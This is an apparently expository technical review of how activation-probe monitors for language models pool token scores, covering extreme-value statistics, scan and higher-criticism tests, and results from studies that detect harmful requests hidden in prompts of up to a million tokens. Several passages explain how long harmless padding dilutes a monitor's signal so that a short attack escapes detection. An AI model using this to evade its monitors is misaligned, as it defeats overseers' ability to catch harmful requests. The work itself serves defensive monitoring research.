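If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of n scores lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.0, 4.3 and 5.3 for the three lengths. *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions* (2018) gives a more exact formula, which subtracts (ln ln n + ln 4π)/(2√(2 ln n)) and yields 2.4, 3.7 and 4.8. If ordinary tokens' scores have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest score in a harmless text is typically about 0.4, 1.7 or 2.8. The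 token scoring 6 in message A is well above this at every length, but the tokens scoring 3 in message B are barely above it at a million tokens.

The maximum rises more with text length when scores have a heavier tail than the normal distribution. If the probability of exceeding a score fell by a factor of e for every extra point, a text 10,000 times as long would have a maximum about 9.2 points higher, compared with 2.4 points in the normal case here.

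The mean behaves in the opposite way. Its standard deviation across harmless texts of n tokens is 1/√n, so it becomes very stable as texts get longer, but a single token's contribution shrinks faster. In message A, this contribution is 0.8 standard deviations of the mean at 100 tokens, 0.08 at 10,000 and 0.008 at a million.

Softmax pooling at a fixed temperature is also fairly stable. For normal scores with standard deviation σ, the pooled score of a long harmless text settles near the mean plus σ²/φ. With σ = 1 and φ = 1, that is about −1 at all three lengths. In a million-token text, one token has too little weight for either a chance peak or a real signal to change the pooled score much.

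### Correlated neighbours

Token scores are not independent, because some of what an activation encodes, such as the topic, stays the same from one token to the next. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) found that in five open models, the similarity between two tokens' activations faded slowly with the distance between them, especially in deeper layers. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into interpretable features, to count how many tokens in a row each feature stayed active. These runs were generally longer in deeper layers. Shuffling the tokens largely removed this difference, so it did not arise simply because some features were active more often.

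Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found in *Priors in Time* that the previous 500 tokens can explain up to 80% of the variance of a token's activation. A token score measures the activation along one direction, so it probably inherits some of this correlation with earlier tokens. How much it inherits depends on the probe's direction, and the 80% figure is for whole activations.

In extreme value theory, the maximum of n dependent scores often behaves like the maximum of θn independent ones (Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues, 2021, *Some variations on the extremal index*). The extremal index θ lies between 0 and 1, and 1/θ is the average number of high scores in a cluster. For instance, if each score is the largest of three successive random values, one large value produces three high scores in a row, and θ is 1/3.

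If a probe's chance peaks came in clusters of ten, θ would be 0.1, and a million tokens would act like 100,000 independent ones. With p = 0.00001, hardmax would then flag 0.01%, 1% and 63% of harmless texts at the three lengths. Clustering lowers the false positive rate, but a threshold chosen on short texts would still flag far too many million-token texts.

Correlated scores do not always produce clusters of peaks, however. Suppose each score equals c times the previous one plus fresh noise. Buriticá and colleagues report that with normal noise θ is 1, so peaks above very high thresholds occur one at a time. With heavy-tailed noise from a Student distribution with α degrees of freedom, θ is 1 − |c|^α. For c = 0.8 and α = 2, θ is 0.36, which means clusters contain almost three peaks on average.

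### Top-k and windows on long texts

Top-k pooling with a fixed k always averages k scores, so evidence is not diluted further as a text grows. In message A, the high token has one eighth of the weight in the top-8 average at any length. The other seven scores are the highest of the rest, which rise with length. With the normal background above, the top-8 average of a harmless text is about −0.2 at 100 tokens, 1.4 at 10,000 and 2.5 at a million. This average starts lower than the maximum but rises slightly more.

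This also weakens the advantage that top-8 pooling gave message B. At a million tokens, message A would also score about 3, because its top eight scores would include seven chance peaks along with its one high token. Making k a fixed share of the text, such as 8%, would keep the average score of harmless text steady as length grows, but a single token's contribution would shrink as 1/n, as it does under the mean.

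Averaging over a window before taking the maximum lowers the peaks that occur by chance. The average of T independent scores has a standard deviation 1/√T times that of a single score, or 0.32 times for T = 10. But averaging also divides an isolated signal by T, so the signal shrinks by a factor of √T relative to the chance variation. The high token in message A is 8 standard deviations above the background. In a ten-token window, it raises the average by 0.8, which is 2.5 standard deviations of the window average. A million-token text reaches that level many times by chance. The best window in message B is 4 points above the background, or 12.6 of these standard deviations.

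Correlation between scores reduces this benefit. If every pair of scores in the window had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.74 instead of 0.32. A window in a million-token text could then reach about 1.5 by chance, not far below message B's score of 2.

Statisticians have long studied this method as the scan statistic, which divides the total of each window by the square root of its length and keeps the highest result. According to *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem* (2025), in a text of n tokens it can reliably detect a run of l scores raised by μ standard deviations only if μ²l is greater than 2 ln n. At a million tokens, a single score would have to be raised by about 5.3 standard deviations, a run of eight by 1.9 and a run of forty by 0.8.

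An operator rarely knows how long the harmful passage will be. *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (2021) notes that a scan can use windows of every length without losing much detection power. The threshold should depend on the window's length, since a text contains many more separate short windows than long ones. *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio* (2011) shows that a scan with a single threshold for all windows is far from optimal for long runs. To be detected, a run of 1,000 tokens in a million would have to be at least 1.4 times as strong as the best method requires.

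### A few strong tokens or many weak ones

Windows help only if the high-scoring tokens are close together. For scattered tokens, the best rule depends on how many there are. The statistician Yuri Ingster determined the limits of what any test can detect in this situation, and Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, used his result to compare practical methods. In their model, the scores of a harmless text are n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a harmful text, n^(1−β) of the scores are higher by

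μ = √(2r ln n)

A larger β means fewer raised scores, and a larger r means stronger ones.

The sum of n scores has a standard deviation of √n. Raising the scores of m tokens by μ adds mμ to the sum, which is noticeable only when mμ is well above √n. A sum therefore detects the raised tokens when there are more than about √n of them (β below 1/2) and misses them when there are far fewer.

For the maximum, the highest of m raised tokens reaches about μ + √(2 ln m), and it has to exceed the chance peak of √(2 ln n). This gives the condition

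r > (1 − √(1 − β))²

No method can do better than the maximum when β is at least 3/4. When β is between 1/2 and 3/4, the best possible method needs only r > β − 1/2, so the maximum misses some detectable signals.

In a text of a million tokens, β = 1/2 corresponds to 1,000 raised tokens and β = 3/4 to about 32. In a text of 100 tokens, they correspond to 10 and about 3. If message B is 100 tokens long, its eight high tokens are close to the range where a sum works. In a million-token text, eight high tokens are so rare that the maximum is the better choice. These boundaries are exact only in the limit of very large n, so for real texts they are a rough guide.

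*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) gives a similar comparison for the sum of squares. To detect a single raised score among n, the sum of squares needs that score to be on the order of n^(1/4) standard deviations above the rest, or about 32 for a million scores. The maximum needs about 5.3 standard deviations, and the plain mean needs on the order of √n, or 1,000.

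Higher criticism, which Donoho and Jin developed from an idea of John Tukey's, also works in the middle range. It counts the scores above some level, subtracts the count expected in a harmless text and divides by the standard deviation of the count in such a text. It repeats this for many levels and keeps the largest result. Donoho and Jin prove that, for large n, the method detects signals throughout the region where detection is possible, without knowing β or r in advance.

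One of the paper's simulations used a million scores, of which 1,000 were raised by μ = 2.04. This moves the mean by about two of its standard deviations, which is weak evidence. But a harmless text would have only about 22 scores above 4.08, while the altered one would have about 43, an excess of more than four standard deviations. When r is below 1/4, the best threshold for counting is 2μ rather than μ, because harmless scores become rare faster than raised ones as the threshold increases.

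### Thresholds that depend on length

Suppose an operator tests hardmax on harmless 100-token texts, with token scores that again have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.3 gives a false positive rate of about 0.1%. At a million tokens, the same threshold flags almost every harmless text. With softmax pooling at φ = 1, a threshold of 0 catches message A at 100 tokens but misses it at 10,000. Neither problem shows up in a test set of short texts. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts and saw both kinds of failure when they tested prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

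The operator can keep hardmax's false positive rate at 0.1% by setting the threshold so that p is about 0.001/n. The threshold then rises from 2.3 at 100 tokens to 3.2 at 10,000 and 4.0 at a million. The token in message A exceeds all three thresholds, but the tokens in message B exceed only the first. An attacker could therefore hide a moderately suspicious request by adding harmless text, though each hundredfold increase in length raises the threshold by less than a point.

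Adjusting the threshold for text length does not let the mean detect a single high token in a long text, because the signal shrinks faster than the chance variation as the text grows. The case is less clear for softmax pooling. At φ = 1 and a million tokens, the high token in message A would raise the pooled score by about 0.013, while chance variation between harmless texts would have a standard deviation of only about 0.002. A threshold fitted to this exact length could in principle detect the difference. But the average token score surely varies with the topic, and variation of even 0.1 between harmless texts would hide the signal.

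The operator can avoid assuming a normal distribution by grouping harmless traffic by length and setting a separate threshold for each group. But measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% requires thousands of harmless texts in each group, and very long ones may be scarce.

### Where real token scores break the assumptions

The calculations above treat ordinary tokens as draws from one fixed distribution. Lubana and colleagues found that the correlations between activations change with position in the text, and that activations vary along more dimensions as the text goes on. A background distribution measured on the first 100 tokens may therefore be wrong for the last 100 of a long prompt.

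Average scores also differ between texts. A security manual may have raised scores throughout, which is a form of strong correlation between its tokens. *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009) points out that perfectly correlated noise is a constant and therefore easy to remove. A monitor could subtract each text's average score, but this would also remove the evidence from a text that is harmful throughout.

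*Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence* (Hall and Jin, 2008) shows that short-range dependence between scores has no first-order effect on the performance of higher criticism. Under strong dependence, higher criticism behaves as if the scores formed large blocks and only one score from each block counted, and methods based on the maximum can then do better.

The tails of the distribution are a bigger concern, since thresholds for long texts depend on very rare scores. In language, isolated high scores often have a cause, such as the name of a pathogen, so their frequency depends on the subject of the text. *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem* proves that tails slightly heavier than those of a normal distribution invalidate the standard thresholds for scanning windows of all lengths. One remedy is to exclude short windows, but an earlier proof from 2020 requires windows much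 longer than (ln n)^12 for a text of n tokens. For a million tokens, that is about 50 trillion, so the proof gives no usable window length.

Donoho and Jin's basic model also raises the scores of all harmful tokens by the same amount, but some words in a harmful request score much higher than others. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reports that allowing the raised scores a different spread from the other scores changes the detection problem substantially.

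Finally, Δ itself may change with length, because the same request can score differently after a short greeting than after 900,000 tokens of code. An operator has to measure this difference on long texts because it can't be worked out from short ones.

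## Comparisons on messages of ordinary length

The best pooling rule for real messages depends on where a probe's high scores fall, which only tests can show. Researchers can compare rules by training probes on the same texts and changing only the pooling. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules this way on six collections of messages, and several studies from 2026 cover other rules, models and targets. The texts in these studies typically range from a single sentence to about 800 tokens.

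### Six rules on high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 training messages, with an average length of about 100 tokens. GPT-4o first invented pairs of situations, such as a chemical plant dumping waste near a coastal town and a school whose pupils had lost interest in composting. It then wrote a high-stakes message for the first situation and a low-stakes one for the second.

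The test texts came from six existing collections and differed a lot from the training messages:

| Test set | Kind of text | Texts | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with a chatbot, including harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful answers | 1,513 | 23 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses tools | 734 | 804 |
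| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 | 785 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 |

GPT-4o also labelled these texts. The researchers dropped the ambiguous ones and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes texts. When they labelled samples themselves, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time.

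The six rules for pooling token scores were the mean, hardmax, softmax with φ = 5, attention pooling, the maximum of 40-token rolling means, and the last token's score. For each rule, McKenzie and colleagues trained probes with three different random seeds and tested them with the same rule.

Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, and the gaps between them were small. The attention probe's AUROC averaged 0.916 over the six test sets. The paper charts the other rules' results without giving the numbers. Attention had the highest average on the development sets, which the researchers used while designing the probes, but softmax scored slightly higher on the test sets. The last-token probe did poorly throughout. Hardmax and the maximum of rolling means also scored lower than the leading rules, except on MTS Dialog, where they nearly matched them.

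The training settings also differed slightly between rules. For example, the early-stopping setting was 10 epochs (passes through the training data) for softmax and 50 for the others. McKenzie and colleagues note that a wider search over these settings might change the ranking. Given how close the top three were, the results don't establish an order among them.

The rolling-mean result is hard to interpret on Aya Redteaming. Most of its prompts are shorter than the 40-token window, so they contain no complete window. If the software shortens the window to fit the text, the rolling mean is the same as the plain mean on those prompts.

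### Is the evidence spread over the whole text?

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the maximum-based rules did worse because they use only a few tokens, while the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of them. One of their tests supports part of this explanation. A classifier they trained on word frequencies alone did far worse on the test sets than the attention probe, so individual words, taken out of context, are a poor guide to the stakes.

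However, a token's score also depends on the text before it, so the score of one token late in a conversation could in principle reflect the whole situation. Hardmax would then work well even though the label depended on every token. The explanation therefore also requires that the probe cannot reliably extract this information from any single position. The poor last-token result is consistent with that, since the model computes the last token's activation from the entire text.

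The last token may be a special case, though, because chat models add formatting tokens around every message, for example to mark where a turn ends. Bajwa and Poesio, who trained probes on part of the same synthetic data, found that these made up 53% of the tokens in a training text. They excluded the formatting tokens, which are the same in high-stakes and low-stakes texts, and noted this as a difference from McKenzie and colleagues' study. The last-token probe in that study may therefore have been scoring a formatting token, and the mean probe was averaging over many of them.

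Bajwa and Poesio got a similar ranking on Anthropic HH-RLHF, even without the formatting tokens. They used a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and fitted each direction to activations pooled in the same way as in the test. With logistic regression, the mean reached an AUROC of 0.774, attention 0.755 and the last token about 0.69. Attention pooling, which is more flexible, was slightly ahead of the mean only on new messages of the same kind as the training data, at 0.996 against 0.993.

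These AUROCs are much lower than the 0.95 that McKenzie and colleagues report for the same test set. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size may be the reason, but McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.887 over the six sets, only 0.029 below the probe on the 70B model. Other differences between the studies, such as the amount of training data and the choice of layer, probably matter too.

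The ranking reversed when Bajwa and Poesio trained probes to detect sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's false claim. In one example, a professor says that Bishkek is in Germany, and the model replies that it is in either Germany or Kyrgyzstan. All replies follow the same template, so almost all the evidence is in the final word or two. Last-token probes did best, with an AUROC of up to 0.879 on arithmetic, a new subject. Mean-pooled probes did worst. Attention pooling stayed competitive because it could learn which tokens to weight. In one reply, it gave 38% of the weight to the token that repeated the user's wrong answer.

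Together, the two results support the idea that the best rule depends on where the evidence is. The results don't show how the maximum compares, because Bajwa and Poesio tested only last-token, mean and attention pooling. They also chose the layer for each target with a mean-pooled probe, which could slightly favour the mean.

McKenzie and colleagues also wrote about 100 prompts by hand to find weaknesses in their attention probe, and in some of these the evidence isn't spread over the whole text. The probe classified a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency", even though its pooling rule takes every token into account. Another prompt asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street. The harmless first half lowered the score, as expected if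 the harmful part is short and the rule averages.

The exception, MTS Dialog, is weak evidence. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that its labels may depend on specific words, which would help the maximum. If so, the other medical set, MT Samples, might show a similar result, but they mention none. MTS Dialog also has only 43 texts of each kind. If a probe's true AUROC is 0.9, the standard error at this size is about 0.035, so a gap between rules could easily shrink or disappear by chance. The error bars in the paper come from repeated training runs and don't include this uncertainty.

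### How close softmax was to the mean

Softmax's good result is sometimes hard to distinguish from a good result for the mean. At φ = 5, a token must score 5 points higher than another to get 2.7 times its weight. How often that happens depends on how widely the probe's token scores vary within a text.

Suppose the scores in a text of n tokens follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The entropy of the softmax weights is then about σ²/(2φ²) below its maximum of ln n, which makes the effective number of tokens in the average about

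n · e^(−σ²/(2φ²))

For a conversation of 276 tokens, the average length in Anthropic HH-RLHF, this gives 270 tokens if σ is 1, 167 if σ is 5 and 37 if σ is 10. Softmax pooling would be almost identical to the mean when σ is 1, but would give little weight to most of the text when σ is 10.

McKenzie and colleagues tuned each probe's settings over a grid of values, so they may have chosen φ = 5 over lower temperatures, which would suggest that sharper weights didn't help on these texts. But the comparison includes only one temperature, so it can't show how performance changes between the mean and hardmax. The softmax result applies to this temperature and to probes with a similar spread of scores.

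### Maximum pooling in later studies

Three studies from 2026 tested different procedures under the name "max pooling", and their results seem to disagree. Hazenoot and colleagues found that max pooling was the best rule for two of three topics. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) found it worse than the mean, and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that it scored up to 0.10 AUROC lower than reading the last token.

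Hazenoot and colleagues classified single sentences from company reports and news articles by whether they concerned environmental, social or governance topics. They pooled activation vectors by taking the maximum in each dimension, and trained a new probe for each pooling rule. This differs from hardmax pooling, which takes the maximum of the token scores, and the probe can learn weights suited to the pooled vectors.

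The last token was most accurate on environmental sentences, at 95.1%, and the maximum was most accurate on the other two topics, at 92.2% and 86.4%. The differences were small. On social topics, the maximum beat the mean by 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points in the four models tested, and each accuracy had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Even on environmental sentences, the maximum was slightly ahead of the last token in two of the four models.

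The last token did much better here than in McKenzie and colleagues' study, possibly because of the prompts. Hazenoot and colleagues inserted each sentence into a prompt that asked whether it contained the topic and often ended with words such as "Final answer:". At the last token, the model was therefore about to answer the same question as the probe. A monitor that reuses activations from an ordinary conversation doesn't have this advantage. The last-token probe was also more sensitive to the prompt's wording. Across seven prompts for governance topics, its accuracy varied by 3.2 to 4.8 points depending on the model, compared with 0.6 to 2.4 points for the mean.

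Hazenoot and colleagues also built paragraphs of ten sentences, with zero to ten of them about the topic, and scored them with the probes trained on single sentences. With the mean, the rank correlation between the score and the number of relevant sentences was 0.82 to 0.93. The mean tracked this number better than the maximum did in five of the six combinations of model and topic where the maximum had been the preferred rule. This sensitivity is useful for measuring how much a text is about a topic. It can be a disadvantage for a monitor, which should usually flag a paragraph with one harmful sentence as reliably as a paragraph with ten.

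Agarwal's benchmark covers 19 pooling rules, 17 properties of text and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most of its passages have 300 to 500 tokens. The properties include toxicity and politeness as well as matters of style, such as whether a passage sounds academic. Agarwal also pooled vectors and trained a new probe for each rule. The table shows average AUROCs for some of them:

| Rule | Average AUROC |
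|---|---|
| Average of the means of four equal parts | 0.7799 |
| Mean | 0.7700 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.7659 |
| One token chosen at random | 0.7649 |
| Last token | 0.7640 |
| Maximum in each dimension | 0.7475 |

Length may explain the maximum's lower score. In a long passage, almost every dimension is likely to have a high value somewhere by chance, so the pooled vectors of different passages become more alike. This would be less of a problem with single sentences. But the two studies also differ in their models, prompts and targets, so length is only a possible explanation.

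Sadeghi and Becker pooled token scores, as hardmax does, but with a direction meant for a different purpose. They computed the direction from activations at the last token of each training text. They then applied it either to the last token of a test text or to every token, keeping the highest score. For the mean, they computed a new direction from averaged activations. They tested three models on true and false answers to questions, and on positive and negative reviews:

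| Target | Model | Last token | Maximum, same direction | Mean, new direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | 0.865 | 0.950 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.956 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | 0.940 | 0.989 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | 0.890 | 0.983 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | 0.928 | 0.991 |

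The maximum was significantly worse than the last token in all six cases. This can happen if, for example, the last token scores 1 in true answers and −1 in false ones, while ten earlier tokens have scores that vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, whatever the label. The highest of the earlier scores is about 3 on average, so it usually exceeds the last token's score and hides the difference between true and false answers. Training under the maximum could push those irrelevant scores down, but fitting a direction only at the last token does not penalize them.

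Sadeghi and Becker likewise conclude only that a direction fitted at the last token doesn't transfer to scoring every token. Their result doesn't show how well a direction fitted for all tokens would do. They also tried taking the maximum token score with a direction computed from averaged activations, and it never beat scoring the last token. That probe, too, had not learned to keep the scores of irrelevant tokens low.

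In the same study, the mean's results again depended on the target. The mean did slightly better than the last token on reviews, where opinions are spread through the text, but none of these differences were significant after correction for multiple tests. It did slightly worse on truthfulness, and the difference was significant in two of the three models.

Among these studies, only the one by McKenzie and colleagues tested hardmax over token scores with a probe trained for it, so there is less evidence against hardmax on short texts than the number of papers suggests. None of the studies tested top-k pooling.

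### Pooling compared with other choices

In several of these studies, the pooling rule mattered less than other decisions. In Agarwal's benchmark, the gap between the best rule and the last token was 0.016, while the method of computing the direction changed the average AUROC by up to 0.147. Bajwa and Poesio's mean-pooled probes for high-stakes conversations differed by 0.037 depending on whether they used logistic regression or the difference of means, about twice the gap between mean and attention pooling.

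The winning rule in Agarwal's ranking divides a passage into four parts, averages each part and then averages the four results. This equals the plain mean when the parts have the same length. A 401-token passage is divided into parts of 101, 101, 101 and 98 tokens, so each token in the last part gets about 3% more weight than the others. Such a small change seems unlikely to improve detection, yet the benchmark shows a gain of 0.010 over the plain mean. Unless the software differs from the published formula, gaps of this size may not reflect the pooling rule. The gap between a random token and the last token is even smaller.

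The benchmark's averages hide large differences between properties. For six of the 17, every rule scored above 0.90, which left little room for improvement. For six others, including toxicity, the best rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. Causation, hedging, contrast and legal formality had average AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.41. Random guessing would give 0.5, so these probes tended to rank passages the wrong way round, although Agarwal calls their results near chance. One possible cause is that the negative examples were rewritten versions of the positive ones. If one version was in the training data and the other in the test data, the probe had been trained on almost the same passage with the opposite label.

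The amount of training data can also change the ranking. McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean did best with small training sets, while attention and softmax needed a minimum number of examples to reach their best results. Attention pooling may need more data because it has two vectors to learn. Softmax pooling has the same number of parameters as the mean, but its token weights depend on the vector it is still learning. It may need more data because an early error in that vector affects both the scores and how much each token counts.

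Labelled examples from the texts a monitor will see helped more than switching between the top three pooling rules. In their summary of the study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 labelled examples from the target collection raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97. They tested this only on the collections for which they had set aside development data.

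### Longer texts and lower false positive rates

Tests on messages of ordinary length provide little evidence about the problems that grow with length. No text in McKenzie and colleagues' test sets was longer than 4,000 tokens. The average ToolACE conversation is eight times as long as their average training message, so a single high score has one eighth as much effect on the mean. In a million-token prompt, it would have 0.01% as much effect as in the average training message. Length also has a mild effect on hardmax in the tested range. If ordinary scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 800 is on average about 0.7 standard deviations above the highest of 100, while the highest of a million is about 2.4 above it.

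AUROC also gives little information about performance at the low false positive rates that a monitor needs. A rule with a lower AUROC could still catch more high-stakes texts at a strict threshold. McKenzie and colleagues give detection rates at a 1% false positive rate for attention and softmax but not for the other rules, so their results don't show whether the mean or hardmax would do better at that rate.

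At that threshold, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes texts. The best language model used as a classifier, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, caught 55%. They conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models they tested could serve alone as a monitor whose false alarms directly affect users. They suggest using probes as a first filter with an FPR of 20 to 40%, followed by a check that uses more compute.

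Even the results at a 1% FPR depend on few texts. In the Mental Health set, 1% of the 270 low-stakes texts is fewer than three. MTS Dialog has only 43 low-stakes texts, so one false alarm gives an FPR of 2.3%, and the threshold has to be above every low-stakes score to stay within 1%. An FPR of 0.1% would be even harder to measure. Only Anthropic HH-RLHF has more than 1,000 low-stakes texts, and there the threshold would depend on the one or two highest-scoring of them. The researchers removed ambiguous texts from all six sets, so the FPR on ordinary traffic could be higher at the same threshold.

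## Tests with a short attack inside a very long prompt

In a 2025 study of probes at Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that averaging token scores hid short dangerous passages in long inputs, and that a different pooling rule detected many of them with the same probe weights. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a harder test that places a request for help with a cyberattack inside a prompt of up to a million tokens. Most of the pooling rules they tried either missed the attacks or flagged too much harmless code.

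### The same weights under two rules

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect attempts to get information about biological weapons. The training set had about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless, each represented by one averaged activation. They then tested the trained weights with two pooling rules, the mean of the token scores and the maximum of their exponential moving average (EMA). The EMA used α = 0.5, which had worked best in preliminary experiments.

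The probes were compared with language models of several sizes trained to do the same job. The four smaller models, labelled XS, S, M and L, use about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computation as the monitored model. On log-space AUROC, the mean probe did worse than XS, and the EMA probe came between S and M.

Their EMA averages probabilities σ(z) instead of logits, which limits the effect of an isolated high score. If ordinary tokens have a probability of 0.1, one token with a probability close to 1 raises the average to 0.55, however high its logit. Two in a row raise it to 0.78, and four to 0.94. With logits, a single extreme token could raise the average by any amount.

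Activations of single tokens vary much more than averages do, so reusing the weights in this way can cause numerical problems. To avoid them, the researchers needed a penalty on large weights 100 times as strong as the one they used for a probe that reads only the last token.

The study doesn't report results by prompt length, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from long prompts. The test set also includes about 2,500 prompts written by people who were attacking other classifiers and had no reason to look for weaknesses in an EMA.

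### A test at the limit of the model's input

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on activations from a layer halfway through Gemini. The training set had only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. They left long prompts out of the training and validation data, mainly because training on them takes far more compute.

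Each long test prompt was built around a short request. Gemini was asked to recall several public code repositories on a related subject, and their code fills the rest of the prompt. The 812 harmless prompts contain an ordinary coding question before or after the code and average more than 900,000 tokens. In the attack prompts, the harmful request comes at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. A 50-token request is about 1/18,000 of a prompt that long.

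The researchers excluded long attacks whose requests also appeared in the training data. Almost all the miss rates in their main results are whole multiples of 1/231, so the final test probably used 231 long attacks.

The researchers trained 100 probes with different random seeds for each design and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This error is a weighted average, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. They chose each probe's threshold to minimize this error, then computed the error on the test sets to get one overall figure per probe.

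### MultiMax and rolling attention

Each head of the standard attention probe takes a weighted average over the whole text. In a text of 500 tokens, a 50-token request gets half of a head's weight if its tokens have query values q·y about 2.2 above the rest. In a text of 900,000 tokens, the same request needs a gap of about 9.8. Training on short prompts does little to produce such a large gap.

MultiMax takes the highest value in each head instead, so adding harmless code can't lower the score. But every head can pick up a value in the code that is high only by chance.

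The rolling attention probe is a compromise. It is a version of the maximum of rolling means that McKenzie and colleagues tested, with windows of ten tokens and attention weights in place of equal ones. For one head, the score of the window that ends at token t is

uₜ = (e^(q·yₜ₋₉) v·yₜ₋₉ + … + e^(q·yₜ) v·yₜ) / (e^(q·yₜ₋₉) + … + e^(q·yₜ))

and the pooled score is the highest uₜ in the text. A token now competes for weight with only nine others. If its query value is 3 above theirs, it gets 69% of the weight in its window, whatever the length of the prompt. Under ordinary attention pooling over a million tokens, the same token would get 0.002%.

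### Missed attacks and false alarms

The table shows the results on long prompts, along with the overall error on all nine test sets. "Hardmax" here means taking one maximum per head.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, maximum of EMA | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
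| Attention in training, hardmax in the test | 0.0% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
| MultiMax in training and test | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax in training and test, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Rolling attention in training and test | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Rolling attention in training, hardmax in the test | 1.73% | 1.85% | 2.50% |

The linear mean missed all but two of the 231 attacks in long prompts, but only 13.69% of attacks in short prompts. Attention pooling missed 9.98% of attacks in short prompts and did little better than the linear mean in long ones. Both failures are expected if the many other tokens in a long prompt dilute the attack's contribution to the pooled score.

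In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the 812 long harmless prompts and missed seven out of eight attacks. In a second set of results with different error weights, it again flagged none of the harmless prompts and missed 92.21% of attacks. This is the opposite of their statement that softmax weighting "overtriggers" on long prompts, meaning it raises too many false alarms. The statement may describe an earlier version of the probe, or it may be a slip. It also concerns only attention pooling, since none of their probes used softmax pooling of the token scores themselves.

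The EMA result partly agrees with Anthropic's. The EMA missed fewer attacks than the mean in all five attack sets, and the false positive rates on short harmless prompts were almost the same, 1.01% for the EMA and 1.05% for the mean. But the EMA flagged 110 of the 812 long harmless prompts, which is the main reason its overall error is higher than the mean's.

Doubling the number of MultiMax heads raised the long-prompt false positive rate from 7.76% to 82.14%. The researchers don't explain this, but chance peaks in the heads' values on harmless text could. If each head's values on such text were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the typical maximum would rise by about 1.0 between 10,000 and a million tokens. The sum over heads would then rise by about 10 with ten heads and 20 with 20 heads. If the heads were independent, the sum's standard deviation across texts would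 grow only by a factor of √2, so the shift would be about 1.4 times as large relative to it. Some of the difference may also be luck, since each figure comes from one selected seed.

A probe can have a high false positive rate at one threshold and still rank long prompts well. The attention probe with hardmax caught every long attack, so a higher threshold for long prompts might have removed many of its false positives while missing few attacks. Kramár and colleagues used the same threshold at every length and do not report AUROC for the long prompts, so their results don't show whether a higher threshold would have worked.

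Only the rolling attention probe kept both error rates low without long training prompts or an automated search. It is unclear whether it should use rolling pooling or hardmax in the test, because the two differ by three missed attacks and five false alarms. By comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the request from its text, missed 6.06% of long attacks and flagged 0.7% of long harmless prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.42% and flagged 0.2%.

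### Random seeds and overlapping error bars

Two probes of the same design can perform very differently depending on the random seed used in training. The table gives the overall test error of three probes out of 100: the median probe, the one with the lowest validation error, and the one that did best on the test sets.

| Probe | Median | Chosen on validation sets | Best on test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
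| Linear, mean | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Linear, maximum of EMA | 8.4% | 8.6% | 4.7% |
| Attention | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| MultiMax in training and test | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% |
| Rolling attention in training and test | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Rolling attention in training, hardmax in the test | 3.1% | 2.5% | 1.9% |

The best attention probe had an error of 1.8%, lower than the best probe of every other design in the table. Missing 88% of long attacks, as the chosen attention probe did, would alone have added about 1.5 points to its error, so it almost certainly caught many more of them. Some attention probes therefore seem to work on long prompts after training only on short ones, but we can't identify them by validating on short prompts. By contrast, the linear mean's best seed was barely better than its median seed.

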